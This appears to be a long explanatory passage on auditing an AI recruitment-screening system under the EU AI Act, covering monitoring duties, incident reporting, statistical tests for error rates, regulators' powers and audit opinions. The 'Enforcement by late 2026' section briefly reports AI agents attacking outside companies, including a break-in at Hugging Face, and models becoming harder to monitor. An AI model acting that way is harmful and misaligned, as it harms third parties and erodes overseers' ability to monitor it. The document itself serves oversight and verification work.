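If the company has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. An error rate slightly above the advertised one probably does not trigger these duties, but good evidence that the system unlawfully disadvantages women may. An auditor's finding can therefore leave a company without its screening system in the middle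 of a recruitment round. The auditor should explain this before starting, because a client who learns it halfway through may prefer not to receive the result.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, to check whether it still complies. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the article does not oblige deployers to give the provider everything it wants. The logistics company could therefore offer its records of whom it invited and hired in exchange for a description of the training data or a few days' access to the model.

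The provider must base its monitoring on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Article 72, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* still reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment systems start. The European Parliament and Council argued that this would let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. However, two suppliers of similar systems may then measure different things, which makes their results harder to compare. An auditor can still test a plan by asking which figure would make the supplier act, how often the supplier calculates it and who receives it.

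### Incidents and corrections

A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring system can be a serious incident.

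Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that affects people in several member states. A provider whose system discriminates against applicants in several countries might therefore have only 2 days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

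These deadlines suit a sudden accident better than a statistical pattern. If the system has scored women lower for two years, the incident has no single date. The supplier might become aware of it when a customer first complains, when an analyst finds the gap, or when a lawyer concludes that nothing justifies the gap. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting, and published a draft for consultation that September.

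Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, though it does not have to wait for their permission. A customer who wants to preserve the faulty version should ask the provider in writing to keep a copy.

A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. Under Article 79, the authority evaluates a system that it has sufficient reason to consider risky, and gives the provider no more than 15 working days to correct any breach. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting the system or taking it off the national market.

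### Checking a claim against the logs

Suppose the supplier's redesigned version is now in use, and the supplier claims in its conformity file that 4 per cent of decisions are wrong. A decision counts as wrong if the system puts an applicant on the other side of the cut-off from two of three recruiters. This measure includes unsuitable applicants who pass as well as suitable ones who fail, whereas the promise in the brochure covered only suitable applicants.

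The logistics company has too few applicants to test the claim quickly, so it pools a year's logs with those of other customers of the same supplier, after removing names. The auditor draws 1,000 of the 24,000 applications at random, including rejected ones. Recruiters who have not seen the scores judge these applications again and find 58 wrong decisions, or 5.8 per cent.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor calculates the standard error, which is the typical amount by which a sample's rate differs from the true one:

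standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0062

The observed error rate of 5.8 per cent is about 2.9 standard errors above the claimed 4 per cent: (0.058 − 0.04) / 0.0062 ≈ 2.9. If the true rate were 4 per cent, fewer than one sample in 200 would contain 58 or more errors.

The sample must include rejected applicants because most of the errors concern them. The system passed 350 of the 1,000 applicants, and the recruiters disagreed in 12 cases. It rejected 650, and they disagreed in 46. An auditor who had checked only those who passed would have found an error rate of 3.4 per cent and accepted the claim. The recruiters considered 384 applicants suitable, and the system rejected 46 of them, or 12 per cent. A supplier can still report an overall error rate of 6 per cent.

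The recruiters also make mistakes. If they misjudge 2 per cent of cases at random, a system with a true error rate of 4 per cent will appear to have a rate of 5.8 per cent, because they will mark some correct decisions as wrong. This explains the difference from the supplier's figure only if the supplier's recruiters were more reliable, since their mistakes would have raised that figure too. To check, the auditor can ask the supplier for 200 of its original test applications and have the new recruiters judge them without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the two panels agree, the difference probably comes from the system or its applicants.

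### The trap of monthly tests

Repeated monitoring raises the risk of false alarms, just as testing many groups does. If the system's error rate really is 4 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 per cent level is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

An auditor who tests every month and reports only the worst one will therefore accuse nearly half of all honest suppliers within a year.

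The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by twelve, so that a month's result must be more unusual to raise an alarm. This controls false alarms but wastes evidence, because each month's test ignores earlier months. If the recruiters judge 80 cases a month, the stricter test raises an alarm only at 10 or more errors in a month. A system whose error rate had risen to 6 per cent would produce that many in only about one month in 47, and the test would have less than a one in four chance of catching it within a year.

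Sequential tests accumulate the evidence instead. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed such methods in the 1940s. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise from 4 to 6 per cent. The auditor starts with the number 1 and updates it after every case:

- for a wrong decision, multiply by 0.06 / 0.04, which is 1.5;
- for a correct decision, multiply by 0.94 / 0.96, which is about 0.979.

The number is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a rate of 6 per cent explains the results so far than a rate of 4 per cent. The auditor raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rate is 4 per cent, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. After 58 wrong decisions and 942 correct ones, the number is about 40, so the claim fails this test as well.

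If the true rate is 6 per cent from the start, the auditor raises the alarm after around 700 cases on average. At 80 cases a month, the auditor has roughly a three in four chance of raising it within a year, with the same amount of reviewing as the stricter monthly tests.

The method is slow to detect a decline in a system that works well at first. After 1,000 cases with a 4 per cent error rate, the number will typically have fallen to about 0.02, and it has to climb back before it can reach 20. A rise to 6 per cent would then take about 1,500 cases to detect. The auditor can avoid this delay by resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. With CUSUM, a false alarm will eventually happen even if nothing is wrong, so the auditor has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare. An auditor who expects a sudden update should probably accept these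 occasional false alarms.

### Silent updates and changing applicants

An auditor cannot tell from an alarm alone what changed. The supplier may have updated the model without telling anyone, or a new warehouse may have attracted applicants whom the model scores badly. The second change is a form of drift, a gradual or sudden shift in the data a system receives or in what the right answers are.

The auditor can tell the two apart by resubmitting the same stored applications every month and comparing any change in their scores with the live error rate.

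| | Stored applications score as before | Stored applications score differently |
|---|---|---|
| Live error rate steady | No sign of change | The system changed, with no measurable harm so far |
| Live error rate higher | The applicants or the jobs probably changed | The system changed, and this may be the cause |

With 500 stored applications, the auditor will almost certainly notice an update that alters the scores of 1 per cent of applicants, but would miss one that affects one applicant in 1,000 about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing stored applications from groups likely to be affected, such as people with career breaks, makes the auditor more likely to notice changes that affect those groups.

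Monthly resubmission also narrows down when a system changed. If the scores changed between 3 May and 3 June, the auditor can compare the decisions before and after those dates and ask the supplier what it released in between. A supplier that rents a language model may not know what changed, because the developer can replace the model behind the service. The supplier's agreement with the developer should require notice of such changes, and the customer's contract should require the supplier to pass that notice on.

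### When outcomes or groups are missing

The logistics company learns how well people work only if it hires them. Performance records may show that high-scoring employees do well, but they don't cover the 600 applicants whom the system scored below 40. A system that rejected half of all good applicants could still have an excellent record among those it passed.

Having recruiters judge the applications again fills part of this gap, though it measures agreement with recruiters rather than performance at work. A more direct method is to interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants. If the company interviews 40 of the 600 and finds that 6 of them become satisfactory employees, the estimate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 29 per cent. That would mean the system had passed over about 40 to 175 people worth hiring. Forty extra interviews are a lot for a company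 that usually holds 180, and the range is still wide, but data on existing employees could not provide this information.

Missing outcomes can also make a system worse. If the supplier retrains the model only on the people its customers hired, the data leaves out the good applicants the model rejected, and retraining reinforces its earlier selection patterns. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. The auditor can ask whether the retraining data includes any applicants the system rejected.

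Data on protected groups is missing for a different reason, since many employers never ask about ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect bias, under the same strict conditions that already applied to providers. The company may therefore be able to collect the data for this purpose, but applicants don't have to answer.

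People who leave the ethnicity question blank may differ from those who answer it. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants answered, and the company invited 140 of them (20 per cent) and 40 of the 300 who did not answer (13 per cent). Comparing ethnic groups among the 700 could then miss a disadvantage among the 300. The auditor should report both rates and avoid guessing ethnicity from names.

### When a change reopens the assessment

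A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This applies even if the modified system stays with its current customer. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

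The Act gives no numerical threshold, so only the extreme cases are clear.

| Change to the screening system | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within limits on data and error rates that the file set in advance | No |
| Retraining under a plan that mentions only "periodic improvement" | Arguable, especially if error rates move |
| Replacing the supplier's own model with a rented language model | Very probably, unless the file planned for it |
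| Selling the system for promotion decisions as well | Yes, if the file covered only recruitment |
| Raising the cut-off from 40 to 60 for one customer | Probably not, if the instructions let customers choose it |

An update that lowers the average error rate may still affect compliance. If errors fall from 6 to 5 per cent overall but rise from 8 to 14 per cent for applicants with foreign qualifications, the accuracy figures in the file are out of date. A supplier that takes "affects compliance" to mean only a worse average will miss such changes.

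An outside auditor can gather much of the evidence on this question. The auditor can use stored applications to show that the scores changed, and a fresh sample to show the effect on error rates. The instructions for use must list any changes the provider planned at the first assessment, so the auditor can check whether this one is listed. If it isn't, the provider has to explain why it did no new assessment. The provider is the first to judge whether one is needed, and for a recruitment system nobody outside has to approve that judgement.

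A customer can also cause a substantial modification. If the logistics company could retrain the model on its own past hires, it might become the provider of the modified system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to cooperate closely with it, which under the amendment includes, where relevant, providing adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. Trade secrets would still limit that access. A company that changes a system can therefore have a better legal claim to information than one that only uses it, though few employers would take on a provider's duties to get that information.

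### What an authority can demand

Article 74 gives a market surveillance authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It can access the data remotely. In the screening example, the authority could look up how many training applications were for warehouse jobs, which the hired auditor can only try to infer from hundreds of queries.

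An authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, the code is necessary to assess conformity, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention a model's parameters, although the rules for notified bodies do, so a provider could argue that the authority has no right to them. The authority could reply that the EU's general market surveillance regulation, 2019/1020, lets it demand technical data about a product and access to embedded software when it needs them to assess compliance. This dispute is likely to arise because a learned model's source code is of little use without the parameters.

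The same general regulation lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. According to Osborne Clarke's text, they can exercise these powers over AI systems remotely. An authority could therefore open an account as an ordinary employer and test the system without the supplier knowing, even if the supplier's standard contract forbids customers to do so.

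If the supplier has built its product on someone else's general-purpose model, the authority, like the supplier, may be unable to get the information it needs about that model. After making all appropriate efforts to obtain it, the authority can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, to enforce access. The AI Office must then, within 30 days, pass on whatever information it considers relevant.

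Under Article 77, equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights work through the market surveillance authority. They could originally request a system's documentation themselves. Since the amendment, the authority must obtain it for them from the provider or deployer if necessary, though they keep any powers under other laws to ask companies directly. They can also ask the authority to organise a technical test, and it must involve them closely. For the screening system, an equality body might request a paired test of career breaks on several customers' accounts. The authority must arrange the test within "a reasonable time", which could be long if it has few technical staff.

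A hired auditor has none of these powers, but Article 85 of the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, which has them. A complaint that includes the 58 errors, the sampling method and the date of a suspected update is much more useful to the authority than a general suspicion of bias. Before complaining, the auditor has to check that the confidentiality agreement allows it.

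### The AI Office's powers over systems

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of some AI systems. These include systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they use, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems that police forces, border authorities or banks themselves provide. A national authority would supervise the supplier in the example, which built its own small model. If a large AI developer sold a screening system based on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise it.

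Under Articles 75a to 75d, the AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request. The company may decline to answer, but any answer must be accurate. The Office can also demand the information by formal decision, backed by fines and by daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can inspect premises and order a company to preserve data, provide access to its systems and explain them.

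The scope of an order for "access" is uncertain. Article 75a lets the AI Office use the powers in Article 74, including the power over source code, which has strict conditions. According to a recital in the amendment, the AI Office may not use a general power to get around legal limits on a related power. A company could therefore argue that the AI Office must try other tests before it orders access to source code.

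The AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. They would work under the AI Office's legal powers and the Act's duty of confidentiality, and would not need the company's invitation. METR's investigators at OpenAI worried that a critical report might discourage future invitations. An independent testing organisation appointed by the AI Office could examine a model in depth without that worry. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company it finds in breach, which might help pay for this work.

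Under "negotiated disclosure" in Article 75d, a company under investigation can see the AI Office's file before an adverse decision, on agreed terms that protect business secrets. If they can't agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The company may therefore eventually read evidence that a customer or auditor gives the AI Office. The provision does not give auditors access to the company's model.

Companies can end a case by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding. It must publish these decisions and any finding of a breach, including the company's name and the main content. While technical standards are missing, auditors of similar systems could draw concrete criteria from these decisions.

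### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office's first known enforcement work has concerned general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the Act. Its powers to enforce that chapter began on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

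AI agents' attacks on outside companies that summer soon tested the new powers. OpenAI had reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

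In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, according to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

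None of these cases tests how an authority would use Article 74 against the supplier of a hiring system, whose duties start only in December 2027. National authorities are still preparing for that work, and member states compared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting on 18 November.

The cases show that even a regulator with strong powers can depend heavily on a company's own account. The company writes the answers to an information request, and someone still has to check them. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies report, including their evaluation results.

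## Reaching an audit opinion on incomplete evidence

The screening auditor now has test results, some of the supplier's records and several refusals, and must use them to reach a conclusion the logistics company can act on. Financial auditors have long faced the same difficulty, such as when a fire destroys a client's records or a manager stops them from counting the stock. Their standards set out what an auditor may conclude in such cases, and AI auditors can borrow most of that system.

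### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that many countries adopt. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) fits AI audits most closely because it covers checks on anything other than past financial accounts. It has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the supplier's error rate is fairly stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

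If the auditor had promised only limited assurance on the supplier's 4.6 per cent error rate, reading the test report, checking the arithmetic and questioning a manager might have been enough. The auditor could then have honestly reported finding nothing suspicious. Reasonable assurance would probably have required scoring real applications, which produced an error rate of 16 per cent for warehouse jobs. In a limited assurance report, the auditor must therefore tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and describe the work so that they can judge it.

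Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability, such as the 95 per cent used for many confidence intervals, because assurance also depends on whether the recruiters judged the applications well and whether the auditor tested the right model. The size of error that matters is the same at both levels, because it depends on what readers need to know.

The auditor has to choose between reasonable and limited assurance before starting. Under ISAE 3000, missing evidence does not justify switching from reasonable to limited assurance later. If it did, a supplier could withhold a damaging file and get a weaker but clean report.

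### Four kinds of opinion

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no important error gives an unqualified opinion, called "unmodified" in the standards. A qualified opinion supports the claim "except for" a stated problem. An adverse opinion rejects the claim. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

Two tests decide which of these applies. An error or gap is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the report. It is pervasive if it affects many parts of the subject, makes up a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to understanding it. IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the South African audit regulator's copy of the international standard on financial audit opinions, combines the tests like this:

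| | Material, but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

The difference between a 5 and a 16 per cent error rate is material because the logistics company might not have bought the system had it known. Losing one week of logs from July would affect only that week, but if the supplier cannot say which version produced any of the year's scores, the gap affects almost everything in the report.

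Both standards use "scope limitation" to mean a restriction that leaves the auditor with too little evidence, so a refusal doesn't count as one if the auditor can get sufficient evidence in another way. The refusal to provide the parameters therefore doesn't affect the opinion on the error rate, which the auditor measured from the system's outputs.

When auditors qualify an opinion because evidence is missing, they write "except for the possible effects" of the gap and explain in the report why it exists. They may not write "subject to", which is too weak under the standard. An auditor who declines to give an opinion must still describe any material errors they know of, so the 16 per cent would have to appear in the report even if the supplier had refused everything else.

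A financial auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole, or disclaims an opinion on them, may not give a clean opinion on one part in the same report, because readers might think it applies to the rest. This is a problem for AI audits, where some claims are much easier to check than others. ISAE 3000 does allow separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, each at its own level of assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that combines reasonable and limited assurance. The screening auditor should therefore agree with the client at the start to report claim by claim.

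### Whether a refusal counts against the supplier

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cites ISA 705 as a precedent. The precedent is weaker than the paper suggests because, as the table above shows, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, never to an adverse opinion, which requires evidence of an error.

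Under the standards, a refusal can still affect the audit in other ways. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version for financial years starting from 15 December 2026, notes that limits imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. Under ISAE 3000, a refusal to provide a requested statement is itself evidence. The auditor can respond by doing more testing and relying less on the supplier's other documents.

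How much an auditor can infer from a refusal depends on what the supplier is withholding. The screening supplier has a good commercial reason to protect its parameters. If it also refused to say how many of its training applications were for warehouse jobs, a figure of little use to a competitor, the auditor would have more reason to be suspicious. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a fair process to arbitrate disputes over withheld information, and a hired auditor would have to write that process into the contract.

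### Relying on another auditor's report

A supplier may refuse to show its model but offer a report from its own auditor. Financial auditors often receive such reports, for example when a client has outsourced its payroll. *ISAE 3402* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022) reproduces the international standard for writing them. A type 1 report covers whether the supplier had suitable controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For a screening system, a type 1 report might confirm that the supplier had a procedure for checking each release for bias, and a type 2 report might also confirm that the supplier followed it all year.

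Before relying on another auditor's report on a supplier, the client's auditor must consider whether the other auditor was competent and independent, what standards that auditor followed, whether the report covers the right period and whether the tests are relevant. The client's auditor must also check any controls that the supplier assumes its customers will have. These requirements are in XRB's *ISA (NZ) 402* (2011), New Zealand's version of the standard on outsourced services.

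That last check could be decisive for the logistics company. Suppose the other auditor concluded in the supplier's report that wrongful rejections are rare, assuming that customers' recruiters read every low-scoring application. If the company's recruiters opened only 20 of the 600 applications that scored below 40, that conclusion doesn't apply to the company, even if the auditor's work was good.

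The client's auditor remains fully responsible for their opinion. XRB's text normally forbids them from mentioning the other auditor in an unqualified report, which stops them from sharing the blame. If they mention the other auditor to explain a qualified opinion, they must add that the mention does not reduce their responsibility.

### Including or excluding a subcontractor

The supplier may depend on another firm, such as the developer of a rented language model. ISAE 3402 gives the supplier's auditor two ways to deal with this. Under the inclusive method, the audit covers the developer's relevant controls as well as the supplier's. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the developer does, but the audit covers only the supplier's controls, including those for monitoring the developer.

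An inclusive audit needs the developer's cooperation, which a small supplier may not get. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from an American accounting firm, lists hosting, security monitoring and offsite backups among the services subcontractors often provide. Carving out the backups from an audit of a hiring tool does little harm, but carving out the language model that scores the CVs would remove the part the customer most needs to know about. A reader who saw only the word "audited" on the cover would not realise that the model had been left out.

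If the excluded service matters to the client's audit, the client's auditor must look for evidence about it elsewhere, and modify the opinion if they can't find enough. The screening auditor could test the complete system through the company's account, since the scores reflect whatever the rented model contributes.

These methods apply to AI only by analogy, because ISAE 3402 deals with controls that affect financial reporting, while ISAE 3000 covers other controls. AI developers publish security certificates from outside auditors, as Gomez and colleagues note, but an information security certificate does not cover how many good applicants a system rejects.

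### Proposals for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines its own four levels of assurance for companies that build the most capable models. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, which were not yet feasible in January 2026, the auditor would accept even less without verifying it.

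The paper treats black-box access with generous query limits as the minimum for any audit. It expects higher levels of assurance to also require records, interviews and deeper access, such as access to the parameters or internal computations, or permission to retrain the model. The highest level also requires ways to discover what the company has left out, such as tracking its computing power closely enough to reveal an undisclosed model, sampling logs at random and paying rewards to whistleblowers.

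These levels describe how deeply the auditor looked, and the auditor's conclusion is given separately by the type of opinion. A level 1 audit can end in an adverse opinion if a few hundred queries are enough to disprove a claim. The paper described level 1 as the peak of practice at the time and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The scheme is not designed for hiring tools, but its rule that findings should lapse when the system changes would suit them.

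A simpler proposal is the "audit card", a standard summary that records, among other things, how much access the auditor had. Goyal and colleagues credit the idea to Staufer and colleagues. A card for the screening audit might look like this:

| Entry | Screening audit |
|---|---|
| Who paid | The logistics company |
| System tested | Version 2.4, through a test account and the recruiters' accounts |
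| Access given | 5,000 queries, the supplier's test records, the company's own records |
| Access refused | Parameters, training data and the 60 test files that the system could not read; the supplier cited confidentiality |
| Supplier's control over the report | 30 days to comment, no power to change findings |
| When the findings lapse | When the supplier releases a new version |

A buyer could read this in a minute and see that nobody had examined the training data. Goyal and colleagues still described audit cards as a proposal in November 2026, and the AI Act does not require them. METR's report on its investigation at OpenAI included much of the same information but did not use the audit card format.

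Internal auditors can also be refused access, for example when a security team won't let them see the model's code. Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors may need into four kinds: structural (e.g. policies and organisation charts), procedural (e.g. system documentation and control designs), operational (e.g. interviews and incident records) and technical (e.g. logs, code and model evaluations). Access to technical information allows better assurance but increases the security risk.

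An internal auditor without technical access could give reasonable assurance that a safety committee met and followed its rules, but should probably give no more than limited assurance on how the model behaves. The auditor should agree these levels of assurance with the board at the start, because under ISAE 3000 a refusal of access halfway through calls for a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks, but in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at leading AI developers went beyond narrow technical claims to cover how the whole company manages risk.

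### The screening audit, claim by claim

The auditor lists five of the supplier's claims and gives a separate conclusion on each.

| Claim | Evidence obtained | Evidence refused | Alternative evidence | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant's first name does not affect the score | 400 pairs of CVs with different names; no score changed | Parameters | Not needed | Unqualified |
| The system screens out no more than 5% of suitable office applicants | Supplier's test of version 2.3: 30 errors in 920 | The 60 files that the system could not read | A rerun on version 2.4 in front of the auditor: 31 errors in 920 | Qualified |
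| The same claim for warehouse applicants | 48 errors in 300 | Parameters | Not needed | Adverse |
| Women reach a score of 70 at least four-fifths as often as men | Scores of 2,000 people; ratio 0.80, interval 0.69 to 0.93 | None | More customers' scores, not yet available | Disclaimer |
| The training data was suitable for warehouse jobs | A signed letter from the supplier | Training data | Test results, which do not reveal the cause of the errors | Disclaimer |

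The auditor can support the claim about names without the parameters because the claim concerns only the scores. No score changed in 400 pairs, so the true rate of change is probably below 0.75 per cent. The auditor had decided beforehand that any rate under 1 per cent would be immaterial. The opinion does not cover equal treatment of men and women, because career breaks can still produce a gap between their scores.

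For the claim about office applicants, the rerun gives an error rate of 3.4 per cent, which is below 5 per cent. But the supplier will not show the 60 unreadable files, which would score 0 in normal use, or say which jobs they were for. If all 60 came from office applicants, the rate would be 91 in 980, or 9.3 per cent. The missing evidence is therefore material, but it concerns a single group of files, so the auditor qualifies the opinion on this claim. The logistics company can deal with the problem by having a recruiter read every CV that scores 0.

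The auditor must decline to conclude on the training data. The supplier's letter is not enough, because under ISAE 3000 a written statement can't replace evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to exist. Unsuitable data could explain the high error rate for warehouse jobs, but so could a badly chosen cut-off or a fault in the CV-reading software. The gap is pervasive because the training data influences every score.

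The auditor disclaimed an opinion on women's scores because the sample was too small, even though the supplier provided what the auditor asked for. The report should make this clear so that readers don't blame the supplier for withholding something.

If the client had wanted one overall opinion on whether the system does what the supplier promises, the warehouse result would probably have made that opinion adverse. The company mainly wants the system for warehouse jobs, so an accurate result for office staff would not make up for it.

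An auditor who uses these categories may claim to follow ISAE 3000 only if they meet all its requirements, including those on ethics and quality control. The IAASB warns that even a vague phrase such as "by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers.

### What to do after a refusal

When management restricts access to evidence in a financial audit, the auditor first asks it to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. If the remaining gap is both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. An AI auditor can follow a similar order, with some extra steps because the supplier is usually not the client.

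1. **Narrow the request.** Instead of the training data, the auditor asks for a table showing how many applications it contains for each type of job, and whose decisions the model learned from. The auditor asks for any further refusal in writing, with reasons, and tells the client's senior management, who can raise it when the contract comes up for renewal.
2. **Propose protected inspection.** The supplier may let the auditor examine 200 training records in a locked room even if it won't send a copy.
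3. **Substitute tests or data.** The auditor identifies which claims the missing evidence affects and looks for another way to test each one. More queries would help with error rates but not with the origin of the training data.
4. **Disclose the limit.** The report states what the auditor asked for, what the supplier refused and why, and which conclusions this affects. Showing both companies the draft gives the supplier a last chance to provide the evidence. It may find the table of job types after all when it sees "disclaimer" next to its own claim.
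5. **Advise restricted use or non-purchase.** The company could use the system only for office jobs, or have recruiters read every warehouse application that scores below 40. If it can't afford the extra reading, it should stop using the system for warehouse jobs. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to keep such recommendations clearly separate from the conclusions.
6. **Notify an authority where the law provides for it.** Once the high-risk duties apply, the company must report certain risks itself, and the auditor can complain to the market surveillance authority if the confidentiality agreement allows it.

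Financial auditing has much stronger rules for reporting a refused opinion or a withdrawal. According to IAASA, auditors of public interest entities in Ireland must tell the relevant authority about anything that may lead them to refuse, qualify or reject an opinion. Auditors who leave a company must generally notify the Irish regulator within a month and give their reason. The AI Act places no similar duty on a hired auditor, so one who withdraws quietly may leave no public trace. A published disclaimer of opinion would usually help other customers more than a quiet withdrawal.

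### Whether a restricted audit is better than none

Critics of restricted audits fear that buyers will mistake a narrow audit for approval of the whole system. Even an audit that is accurate within its limits can mislead people who see only the press release. In January 2021 HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who had read the audit report, objected that it covered one narrow use. It left out the assessments that had drawn the most criticism, including those that analysed faces.

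A supplier that can call its product "audited" after a week of queries also has less reason to allow a deeper examination, and auditors who insist on one may lose the work to those who don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient, and expects them to become less tolerable as AI becomes more capable.

Restricted audits have still found serious faults. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used only black-box access to test three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. One product misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

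When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of these women. The size and timing of the three companies' improvements suggest that publishing the first results put pressure on them, although Amazon and Kairos are a small comparison group and might have been behind anyway.

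Both sides can be right, because finding a fault takes much less access than ruling one out. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the parameters to prove that the software failed. If they had found no difference between groups with the same access, they could have drawn only a much weaker conclusion, limited to photographs like theirs.

The value of a restricted audit also depends on what the buyer would do without it. The logistics company had already bought its system based on a brochure, so even a restricted audit was an improvement. A hospital that would otherwise have waited for better evidence before buying a diagnostic system could be worse off with a reassuring report that omits the main risk.

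An auditor should therefore take on restricted work only if the report can state its limits and the supplier may not quote the favourable findings without those limits. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must also normally turn down an assurance engagement if the client's own restrictions would lead to a disclaimer. The screening supplier is not the client, and it refused access after the audit had begun, so the auditor could reasonably carry on. Next year's auditor will know about the refusal in advance, and should not promise an opinion on the training data unless the supplier has agreed to give access.
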